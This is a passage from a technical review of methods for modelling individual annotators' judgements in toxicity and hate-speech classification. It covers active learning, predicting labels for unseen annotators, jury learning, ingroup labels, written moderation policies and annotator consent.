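Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, use a model with one head per annotator and compare several selection rules. One rule picks the comment and annotator for which that annotator's head is least certain. Another combines the scores of all the heads and picks the comment with the least certain result. If one head gives a comment a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, both are fairly confident, but their combined probability is 0.5, so only the second rule would select the comment. Wang and Plank recommend using the second rule to choose comments and then asking every available annotator to label them, which did better in early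 tests than asking one annotator at random.

Wang and Plank simulated annotation by revealing existing labels a batch at a time, using the Gab Hate Corpus and HS-Brexit, where six people labelled all 1,120 tweets. F1 levelled off after about 30% of the labels. In one example, it had reached 52.3 on majority labels by then, compared with 55.8 for the full data. They describe this as a saving of up to 70%.

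Much of that saving probably comes from stopping early rather than from the selection rules. On the Gab Hate Corpus, there was no obvious difference in majority-label F1 between the rules and random sampling, though the rules did help predict individual labels and disagreement. But 30% of that corpus is still about 1,400 labels per annotator, and the method works only if the same annotators remain available throughout.

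Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, choose a comment and then a single annotator to label it. Their rules for choosing the annotator include picking someone at random, the person whose previously labelled comments are least like the new one, or the person least like the other available annotators. The model has a single output trained on soft labels, so the annotators' identities affect only which labels it is trained on. The paper describes an earlier method, by Baumler and colleagues (2023), as aligning the model's uncertainty with that of the annotators.

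The table gives results on DICES-990, where each conversation has about 73 labels. The last two columns give the model's score against each annotator's own labels, averaged first over all annotators and then over the tenth it predicts worst.

| How the labels were chosen | Labels saved | F1, majority label | F1, average annotator | F1, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, no selection | 0% | 59.0 | 37.1 | 12.3 |
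| Random conversations, all their annotators | 0.1% | 59.1 | 41.4 | 13.3 |
| One random annotator at a time | 36.8% | 53.2 | 43.2 | 16.7 |
| Annotator with the least similar past comments | 38.2% | 63.1 | 43.9 | 18.4 |
| Annotator least like the others | 30.0% | 58.9 | 43.1 | 16.9 |

Picking annotators at random saved almost as many labels as the best rule, so most of the saving comes from collecting one label at a time instead of all 73 at once. The best rule had a much higher F1 on majority labels than random choice, but its advantage for the average annotator was under one point. That difference means little, because the training procedure alone can change this score by several points. The second row used 99.9% of the labels and still scored 4.3 points higher for the average annotator than the first.

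The savings would also be hard to achieve in practice. Van der Meer and colleagues ran the whole process and then counted the labels used up to the best model. A real project would have to buy labels beyond that point to learn that the model had stopped improving.

Choosing which annotator labels a comment adds little when each comment has few labels. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has about three labels per comment, several versions of this method needed about 60% fewer labels, but so did ordinary active learning with randomly chosen comments. Each comment had too few annotators to choose between.

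A project could also decide in advance which comments need more labels. *Who and What?* (2026), a statistical analysis of how comments and annotators interact, concludes that some comments are uncontroversial, while others need more annotators, from more varied or more specific backgrounds. For example, it suggests having many women of different backgrounds label slurs against women. This recommendation is based on patterns in existing labels, not on tests of classifiers trained on data collected this way.

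### Which method suits which dataset?

The table matches methods to some of the datasets described earlier.

| Dataset | Annotators per comment | Labels per annotator | What the labels can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | about 3 | about 4,800 | Heads or embeddings; only crude soft labels |
| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | 350 | Precise soft labels; offsets and short embeddings |
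| D3CODE | at least 24 | 40 | Good soft labels; shrunken offsets |
| Kumar toxicity data | 5 | about 31 | Soft labels for average fit; shrunken offsets |
| Insta-CTSR | 5 | unknown | Soft labels for average fit; nothing about individuals |

Per-annotator heads become a reasonable choice at around 1,000 labels per person. Davani and colleagues' results on GoEmotions looked better after they dropped annotators with fewer labels than that, although the evidence was weak. Even then, heads may not be the best option, since Sarumi and colleagues' identity token scored higher than heads on the Gab Hate Corpus, though with a different encoder. With a few hundred labels, a short embedding that starts from the shared judgement is safer. With a few dozen, a model can estimate little more than an offset, which needs shrinking.

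These limits are rough, because none of these experiments varied the number of labels per annotator while keeping everything else the same. The Gab Hate Corpus has enough labels for such an experiment. Researchers could hide all but 50, 200 or 1,000 of one annotator's labels, retrain each type of model, and see how many labels each type needs to predict that person's labels better than an annotator-blind model does.

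## What can a model predict for an annotator it has never seen?

Per-annotator heads and annotator embeddings exist only for people whose labels the model has trained on. A site that wants to predict how its own users would judge a comment therefore has a cold-start problem, because the model has few or no labels from nearly all of those users.

### Splitting by comment or by annotator

Most of the experiments described so far avoid the problem of unseen annotators because they split the data by comment, which leaves the same people in training and testing. Mokhberian and colleagues, for example, designed AART to predict a known annotator's label for a new text. A split by annotator keeps the test annotators out of the main training data.

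Orlikowski and colleagues used both kinds of split. Annotator ID numbers greatly improved predictions for known annotators but hardly helped with unseen ones, since the model had learned nothing about IDs that were not in its training data. They note that the embeddings of Deng and colleagues also did no better than a text-only model on unseen annotators.

Three other studies split their data by annotator and give the model some labels from each new person: *Controversy and Conformity* (Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues, 2021), *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024), and *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025).

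| Study | Harm data | Are the test comments new too? | Labels from each new annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | offensiveness, chatbot safety | not always | 0 |
| Kanclerz and colleagues | aggression on Wikipedia | yes | 1–20 |
| Golazizian and colleagues | hate speech | yes | 16–128 |
| Sorensen and colleagues | toxicity, chatbot safety | not always | 2 or more |

The third column matters because a model trained on other people's labels for a test comment can use them to estimate how people judge it. On a live site, both the comment and the user are usually new.

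### Predicting without any labels

The simplest remedy is to treat a new person as the average annotator. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022), which is not about harm, averages the vectors of all known annotators and predicts with the result. This differs from averaging their predictions. Suppose a comment scores 4 with one annotator's vector and −1 with another's, which correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27. If the score is linear in the vector, the average vector gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while the average of the two predictions is 0.63. The average prediction is the better estimate of whether a new person from the same pool will call the comment harmful. A model trained on individual labels without annotator identities estimates this probability directly, so any personalized method should have to beat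 that model.

A model could use a profile of an unseen annotator in place of the missing labels, but demographics add almost nothing. Sorensen and colleagues also found only small, statistically insignificant gains from demographics on toxicity and chatbot safety. A short questionnaire about what a person finds offensive might work better. Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking people about their values directly, but they tested only descriptions inferred from people's labels.

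### Updating a threshold after 5 and 20 labels

With a few labels, a site can keep the trained model frozen and fit one offset b for the new annotator. If known annotators' offsets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ, and follow a bell curve, the most probable value of b satisfies

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = b/τ², with pᵢ = sigmoid(tᵢ + b).

The left side is the number of comments the person called harmful minus the number the model predicts at offset b. The right side pulls the estimate towards the average annotator.

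Suppose τ is 1 and the new annotator labels comments that the average annotator has a 50% chance of calling harmful. The new annotator calls 4 of the first 5 harmful, and 16 of the first 20. In the table, the threshold is the average annotator's probability above which the model predicts that this person will answer "harmful". The range covers one standard deviation of b in each direction.

| Labels | Called harmful | Estimated offset | Probability for the next such comment | Threshold | Range of the threshold |
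|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 50% | 50% | 27–73% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.68 | 66% | 34% | 20–50% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.08 | 75% | 25% | 18–35% |

After five labels, the annotator looks strict but could still be average, which becomes unlikely after 20. The estimate also depends on how much known annotators differ. If τ were 0.4, the first five labels would lower the estimated threshold only to 45%.

The choice of comments also matters, because a label's information about the offset is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator labels the comment harmful. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2%, so one label on a doubtful comment gives about as much information as 13 labels on obviously harmless ones.

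### Personalised models of Wikipedia comments

Kanclerz and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They divided 2,450 annotators into ten groups, trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, rotating through all ten. Before predicting a new annotator's labels, the model received up to 20 of that person's labels on other comments, summarised in one of three ways:

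- how often the person agreed with the majority
- the average text vector of the comments they called aggressive, and of those they did not
- a full list of the comments, with their text vectors, the person's labels and how other people had voted

With only four labels, the first summary raised the F1 for aggressive comments 5.7 points above that of a text-only model, and the second raised it 7.3 points. The full list did best with 18 labels, scoring more than 10 points above the text-only model. On the most contested tenth of the test comments, its F1 was 44.0, versus 21.3 for the text-only model. Labels helped most when they came from comments that other annotators had disagreed on, as expected from the calculation above.

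These gains probably come from thresholds alone. The model is a logistic regression, so a person's summary, however detailed, shifts the score of every comment by the same amount. An annotator's vector probably does the same in AART. The text model was weak because it averaged word vectors, which ignores word order, so the gain over a modern encoder might be different.

*What if Ground Truth is Subjective?* (Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues, 2022) compared models that could learn more than a threshold, but tested them only on annotators who also appeared in training. Kocoń and colleagues introduced these models in 2021. The table gives results on the Wikipedia data, where annotators had about 337 labels each.

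| Model | What it uses about the annotator | F1, aggressive comments |
|---|---|---|
| TXT-Baseline | nothing | 52.7 |
| HuBi-Formula | how far their label frequencies differ from other people's | 60.5 |
| HuBi-Medium | a learned vector, multiplied entry by entry with the text vector | 65.5 |
| UserId | an identity token in front of the text | 70.0 |

HuBi-Formula adds the annotator's frequencies to the input of a single linear layer, so it too can only shift a threshold. HuBi-Medium scores 5 points higher, which suggests that annotators also differ over particular content. However, its learned vector may just estimate the threshold better. UserId's lead is harder to interpret because UserId was the only model that also retrained the encoder. For a new annotator, a site could calculate HuBi-Formula's frequencies immediately, but the other two models would need further training.

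In *PALS*, Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues (2023) studied which comments each person should label. Their model learned an offset for each annotator, and they added labels one at a time, up to 14 per person. Performance levelled off after about 5 labels per person for aggression, 8 for toxicity and 12 for a dataset of unhealthy conversations. On the aggression data, four labels on well-chosen comments worked better than 14 on randomly chosen ones.

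These numbers don't show how many labels it takes to learn about one person. Each step added a label from every annotator (more than 3,700 in the aggression data), so the model also learned more about the text. The study compared selection rules with random choice but not with an annotator-blind model. A site can also identify divisive comments only after several people have labelled them, although it could collect one set and show it to every new user.

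### Few-shot adaptation of a whole model

The method of Golazizian and colleagues has two stages. First, a few annotators label the whole training set, and the researchers train a model with a head for each of them. Then each new annotator labels only k comments (k = 16, 32, 64 or 128), and a copy of the first model continues training on those labels. As described, this step retrains the copy rather than just fitting an offset.

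They tested four ways to choose the k comments:

- at random
- an equal number with each majority label among the first annotators
- those on which the first annotators disagreed most
- an equal number with each of the new annotator's own labels

The last rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the person's labels before asking for them. The average annotator in HS-Brexit calls about 13% of tweets hateful, so they would have to label about 500 random tweets to find 64 hateful ones.

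The main tests used HS-Brexit, with six annotators, and a new corpus of 2,000 Reddit posts that 24 students labelled as about morality or not. Every annotator labelled every item in both datasets. A third test used 16 annotators from the Gab Hate Corpus. The baseline has a head for each annotator. The table gives F1 on individual labels with RoBERTa-base, averaged over the first annotators and the new ones.

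| | HS-Brexit | Moral judgement | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators in the first stage | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Baseline, all labels | 43.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| Baseline, the same share of labels | 41.7 | 76.3 | 41.7 |
| New method, 16 random comments | 42.2 | 79.5 | 45.5 |
| New method, 128 random comments | 43.9 | 79.8 | 46.3 |
| New method, 128 comments balanced by the person's own labels | 47.1 | 78.1 | 46.6 |

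With 128 randomly chosen comments per new annotator, the method beats the full baseline by 0.8 to 2.2 points on all three datasets. The larger gains reported for HS-Brexit depend on the unavailable rule. With RoBERTa-large, that rule beat the full baseline by 3.8 points, while random choice beat it by 2.0. With Llama 3, random choice with the same first-stage shares did slightly worse than the full baseline on both HS-Brexit and moral judgement.

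The saving in labels is smaller than reported, because the reported budgets leave out the k labels from each new annotator. Including 128 labels from each of the 18 new students raises the budget from 25% to about 30% of all labels. On HS-Brexit, including the new annotators' labels raises it from 50% to 56%.

It is less clear that the model learns about the new people. On moral judgement, going from 16 to 128 random labels per person adds only 0.3 points. The average student called 64% of posts moral, so if F1 is for the "moral" label, always predicting "moral" would score about 78, as good as the full baseline. The study doesn't report how well the first-stage model predicts new annotators before it has any of their labels, and it doesn't include an annotator-blind model. Much of the gain could therefore come from training the first stage on a few people with many labels each.

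Without the first stage, a model trained on 16 random comments scored 23 points lower on HS-Brexit and 12 points lower on moral judgement. Golazizian and colleagues found that performance did not fall when new annotators agreed less with the first group. They also report that F1 varied less between annotators, but on HS-Brexit this again depends partly on how they chose the comments. The standard deviation across annotators was 0.130 with the full baseline, 0.093 with the unavailable rule and 0.131 with random choice.

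### Similar annotators and labels in the prompt

A site can also adapt to a new annotator by putting their labels in a language model's prompt instead of training on them, as the leading systems in the 2025 shared task did. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on half of the annotators and evaluating it on the other half. They compared it with the same model trained on individual labels without information about the annotator, a control that the few-shot study lacks.

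Adding a person's earlier labels significantly improved both accuracy and log loss on the Kumar toxicity data and on DICES-990. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also used each person's labels to write a "value profile" describing what that person seems to care about. The profiles kept more than 70% of the improvement in log loss. A person can read and correct their profile, but it is still a guess about their values, and they may not want a site to make one.

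Each DICES annotator gave about 400 labels, and the experiment built that person's profile from a random number of them, from two to all but two. New annotators therefore supplied about 200 labels on average before the model made any predictions.

Value profiles can also be used to match a new annotator with similar known ones. The method selects a few profiles to represent clusters of people, then assigns a new person to the one that best predicts the labels they have already given. Unlike clustering by agreement, this doesn't require people to have labelled the same comments. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the improvement from individual labels, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. The two profiles mainly describe high and low tolerance of offensive language, so much of what the model learns about new annotators there may again be a threshold. On the toxicity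 data, clusters kept much less of the improvement, perhaps because people there differ in more than strictness.

Sorensen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities for new annotators were well calibrated to those annotators' labels. But they checked calibration for each dataset as a whole, so errors for strict and lenient annotators could have cancelled out.

### How many labels are enough?

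No study establishes how many labels personal prediction generally needs before it starts to beat the average annotator. The lowest figures come from the Wikipedia experiment, where Kanclerz and colleagues report a significant gain from a single label and recommend four or five as a compromise between accuracy and effort. The experiment used a weak text model and a single dataset of comments that divided people.

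In theory, even a new annotator's first label should improve predictions on average if the model shrinks that annotator's estimated offset correctly, because the predictions then move away from the average annotator's only as far as the evidence justifies.

Learning a new annotator's views on particular content should take far more labels. In the earlier example of religious jokes, the prediction changed only after 100 to 150 labels, even though the model already included both types of annotator. None of these studies compares an offset with a richer model of new annotators as the number of labels grows. DICES-350 would suit that comparison because every annotator labelled the same 350 conversations. Researchers could hold out some annotators and some conversations, reveal 5, 20 or 100 of each held-out annotator's labels, and compare both models with an annotator-blind one.

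## Whose judgement should the classifier act on?

A platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Even if its classifier could perfectly predict how every annotator would judge the comment, the platform would still need a rule for turning those judgements into one decision.

### Three rules for the same predictions

Suppose a model predicts how ten annotators would judge three comments about a minority group. Three of the annotators belong to that group. One comment contains a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the group have adopted as a friendly or proud term. The table shows how many annotators the model predicts would call each comment harmful, and what would happen to it under each of three rules.

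| Comment | Group members | Others | Simple majority | At least 30% object | Half the weight to group members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post with a reclaimed slur | 0 of 3 | 6 of 7 | remove (60%) | remove | keep (43%) |
| Joke based on a stereotype | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | keep (40%) | remove | remove (57%) |
| Criticism of a custom | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 | keep (30%) | remove | keep (31%) |

The last rule gives the three group members half of the total weight and removes a comment if the weighted share is above 50%. For the joke, the share is ½ × 3/3 + ½ × 1/7 = 57%. Compared with the simple majority, this rule removes the joke but restores the post with the reclaimed slur, so extra weight for the targeted group can make moderation either stricter or more lenient.

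If a model predicts the same label for every annotator, such as the majority label, each share is 0% or 100% and all three rules give the same answer.

### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning*, by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, makes the choice of annotators explicit. The operator fills each of twelve seats by naming a particular annotator or giving a description such as "Black woman" or "conservative".

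A model then predicts each juror's toxicity rating, from 0 to 4. It joins the comment's vector, from the encoder BERTweet, to learned vectors for the annotator and the annotator's groups. The group vectors are trained on every member's labels, while the annotator's vector captures how that person differs from their groups. The joined vectors go into a Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. Its cross layers multiply features together, so an annotator's effect on the rating can depend on the comment. Its ordinary layers learn other combinations of features.

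The system reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. It fills each seat with a random annotator who fits the description.
2. It predicts the twelve ratings and averages them.
3. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.
4. It calls the comment toxic if the median is at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic".

The median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the outcome, and the spread between juries shows how much the verdict depends on who fills the seats. But over 100 draws, most differences between individuals cancel out, so the verdict will usually be close to the average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats.

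Averaging ratings is also a choice, and it can change the verdict. If four jurors rate a comment 4 and eight rate it 0, the average is 1.33 and the verdict is "toxic", although a majority vote would make it "not toxic". The system uses averages for rating scales and majority votes for yes-or-no labels.

The seats can also depend on the comment, for example by giving women six seats when a comment mentions #MeToo. Another extension searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose one group's mean predicted rating is 0.6 and another's is 1.5. A jury with eight members of the first group and four of the second averages 0.9, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 0.975, and moving two raises it to 1.05, which reverses the verdict.

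### How accurate are the jurors, and what do juries change?

Gordon, Lam and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 individual ratings of 5,000 new comments from the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. Its mean absolute error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for an annotator-blind model with the same encoder. The version whose only information about annotators was their groups had an error of 0.81, so it achieved about a third of that improvement. The annotator-blind model had a much higher error for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while jury learning had nearly equal errors for the two groups (0.65 and 0.62).

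Differences in annotators' thresholds could explain some of the drop from 0.90 to 0.61. The paper notes that Kumar and colleagues had already made a standard toxicity classifier far more accurate for individual annotators by adding one offset for each.

The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary platform, allocating seats by gender, race and political affiliation. They analysed 16 of the juries. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. In the original dataset, 74% of the annotators for an average comment were White. Non-White members held about three quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share in the dataset.

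On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the annotator-blind classifier's decisions. That figure reflects more than the choice of jurors, because the jury system also uses a different model. The two models would disagree on some comments even if the jury matched the original annotators exactly. A fairer test would use the same model for the moderators' juries and for a jury with the dataset's own composition, and count how many verdicts differ.

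Annotators disagreed more about the reversed comments (46.4% of pairs) than about the others (37.2%). This difference is consistent with an effect of jury choice, but a change of model would also produce it, because comments close to the threshold are both the most contested and the easiest to reverse.

### Labels from the targeted group

A platform could instead collect labels from the people a comment targets. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this in *ModelCitizens* for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. The posts come from a collection of machine-generated statements, and a language model wrote conversations around many of them. Three members of the targeted group (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated how toxic each post would be to that group.

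The ingroup and outgroup disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Part of this is chance, since majorities from two panels of three would differ 34% of the time on a post that 30% of each population found toxic. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real difference. When the two groups disagreed, the outgroup was more often the one that called the post toxic, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, it was more often the ingroup. Acting on the targeted group's judgement would therefore leave up more posts about some groups and fewer about others.

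The researchers then trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of labels and tested it against ingroup labels on 669 posts.

| Training labels | Accuracy on ingroup labels |
|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that ingroup labels should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity. But ingroup labels beat combined labels by 0.3 points, or two posts, and outgroup labels alone provide nearly three quarters of the improvement from training. The combined labels may do well partly because they draw on six people instead of three, which makes them less noisy. A fairer comparison would use the same number of annotators for each type of label.

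Models trained on this dataset scored higher than existing tools. The best of those tools, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 69.7%, and the Perspective API scored 58.6%. Since about 40% of the posts are toxic, labelling every post "not toxic" would score about 60%.

### Is disagreement an error under a written policy?

Many platforms moderate according to a written policy, so what annotators personally find harmful may not matter. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgement, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a standard that somebody else has written. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups, which labelled the same 200 tweets under different instructions.

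| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Under such guidelines, a dissenting label probably means that an annotator misapplied them or that they are unclear. A model trained to reproduce those labels learns to misapply the policy, so it makes more sense to correct the labels and guidelines than to model each annotator. The short definition made no such difference, which suggests that when annotators get only a sentence or two of instructions, their labels still mostly record their opinions.

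Guidelines can't settle every case, however, and Röttger and colleagues accept that some subjectivity will remain. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation under written rules, an adjudicator settles disagreements about what the rules are, but annotators may treat a post as underdetermined instead of forcing an answer.

High agreement also shows only that annotators applied a policy consistently, not that the policy is good. Whoever wrote the guidelines already decided whose judgement counts, though others can read the guidelines and challenge them. A platform can train its classifier on prescriptive labels and use descriptive ones to estimate how many users would object to its decisions.

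### Can a few annotators stand in for a group?

A seat for "a Black woman" may lead the operator to treat one person's answer as the view of Black women, but members of a group can differ widely. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. Six to nine people judged 100 posts for each slur. Even when told to assume that a post's author belonged to the community, they agreed little on whether a moderation model should report it (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 to 0.20). The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, but they disagreed despite this shared background.

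Jury learning addresses part of this by modelling individual annotators, drawing 100 juries and showing where each juror falls within their group. It also doesn't allow jury seats for groups with too few annotators in the data. But all the juries come from the same pool of annotators, so agreement between them can't show how group members outside that pool would have judged the comment.

Choosing the right annotators would also not make up for missing context, because a classifier that sees only the text must give the same answer whoever wrote it. Chance and colleagues found that, for posts with the slur against Black people, the average gap between the Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 when the author was not Black and 0.42 when the author was Black. They found no such difference for the slur against gay people.

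### Careless labels and consent

Keeping every annotator's labels includes those from people who weren't paying attention. Random slips mostly average out in training, but a model can learn to imitate someone who always clicks "harmful". Such annotators matter most when the threshold is low. Suppose they make up 10% of the pool. A 30% threshold is then reached when only 22% of the other annotators object, and a 50% threshold when 44% do.

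Discarding every annotator who often dissents would remove sincere minorities as well as careless annotators. Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with themselves, or letting them discuss their answers. Repeated comments and hidden test comments, like those in MuDAS, can catch carelessness without penalising people for unusual views.

Modelling annotators also raises privacy questions. Choosing a jury may require knowing annotators' sexual orientation or politics, and *Jury Learning* warns that an attacker could link such records to a real person. It suggests telling annotators about this risk and studying methods that limit what a model reveals about any individual.

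People who agree to label comments have not necessarily agreed to let a model predict their judgements. When Xu and colleagues collected ratings of doctors' communication, they told annotators in the consent form that the labels would train models to predict how annotators rate. They also said the models wouldn't be deployed at this stage, so a company that wanted to use them would need to ask again. Withdrawing consent later is difficult because an operator can delete someone's head or embedding, but the shared encoder has also learned from that person's labels.

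### Who chooses the jury?

An operator can pick a jury to get the decisions it wants. *Jury Learning* acknowledges that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid taking a position or to escape blame. Whoever selects the jurors then decides whose judgement counts, which the annotators' votes would otherwise determine.

The usual majority vote involves the same choice, because it gives power to whichever annotators the dataset's builders happened to recruit. Jury learning at least makes that choice visible. Gordon, Lam and colleagues insist that the platform remains responsible for the outcome. They also propose that platforms publish their juries and let outsiders try different ones, but publication helps only if users can also get the jury changed.

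Human review doesn't avoid the problem either, because a moderator who receives a comment that divides people still needs a rule for deciding. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) recommends using signals checked against annotator disagreement to decide which value-laden posts to escalate, since a model's own confidence can be highest where people disagree most. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests such signals by how well they find the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. However, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* points out that which comments count as contested also depends on who labelled them.

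### Which training methods leave the choice open?

| Training labels or method | What an operator can still choose | What is already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | How high the model's score must be | Who counts, and that the majority decides |
| Soft labels | What share of annotators must object | Who counts, and with what weight |
| Majority labels from the targeted group | How high the score must be | That only this group's majority counts |
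| Per-annotator heads or embeddings | The required share and each annotator's weight | Who is in the pool |
| Labels under a written policy | How certain the model must be | What the policy forbids |

A soft-label model could apply the first two rules in the opening example but not the third. At best, it would output 0.6 for the post with the reclaimed slur and 0.4 for the joke, so any threshold that removed the joke would remove the post too. The model gives only one output per comment, which is also why soft labels left the gap between men and women unchanged in the irony experiment.

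Per-annotator heads and embeddings can support the third rule only if the dataset records annotators' groups. The Gab Hate Corpus has anonymous annotator identifiers, so an operator could set a threshold of 30% of annotators objecting but couldn't give more weight to annotators from the group a post targets. A model that takes annotators' profiles as input, such as Fleisig and colleagues' model, can predict ratings for members of that group directly. Averaging all the heads, as in the HateXplain experiment, loses this flexibility because it gives every annotator the same weight.

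A platform that might change its decision rule therefore has a reason to store individual labels, with the annotators' consent, even if its current classifier has only one output.
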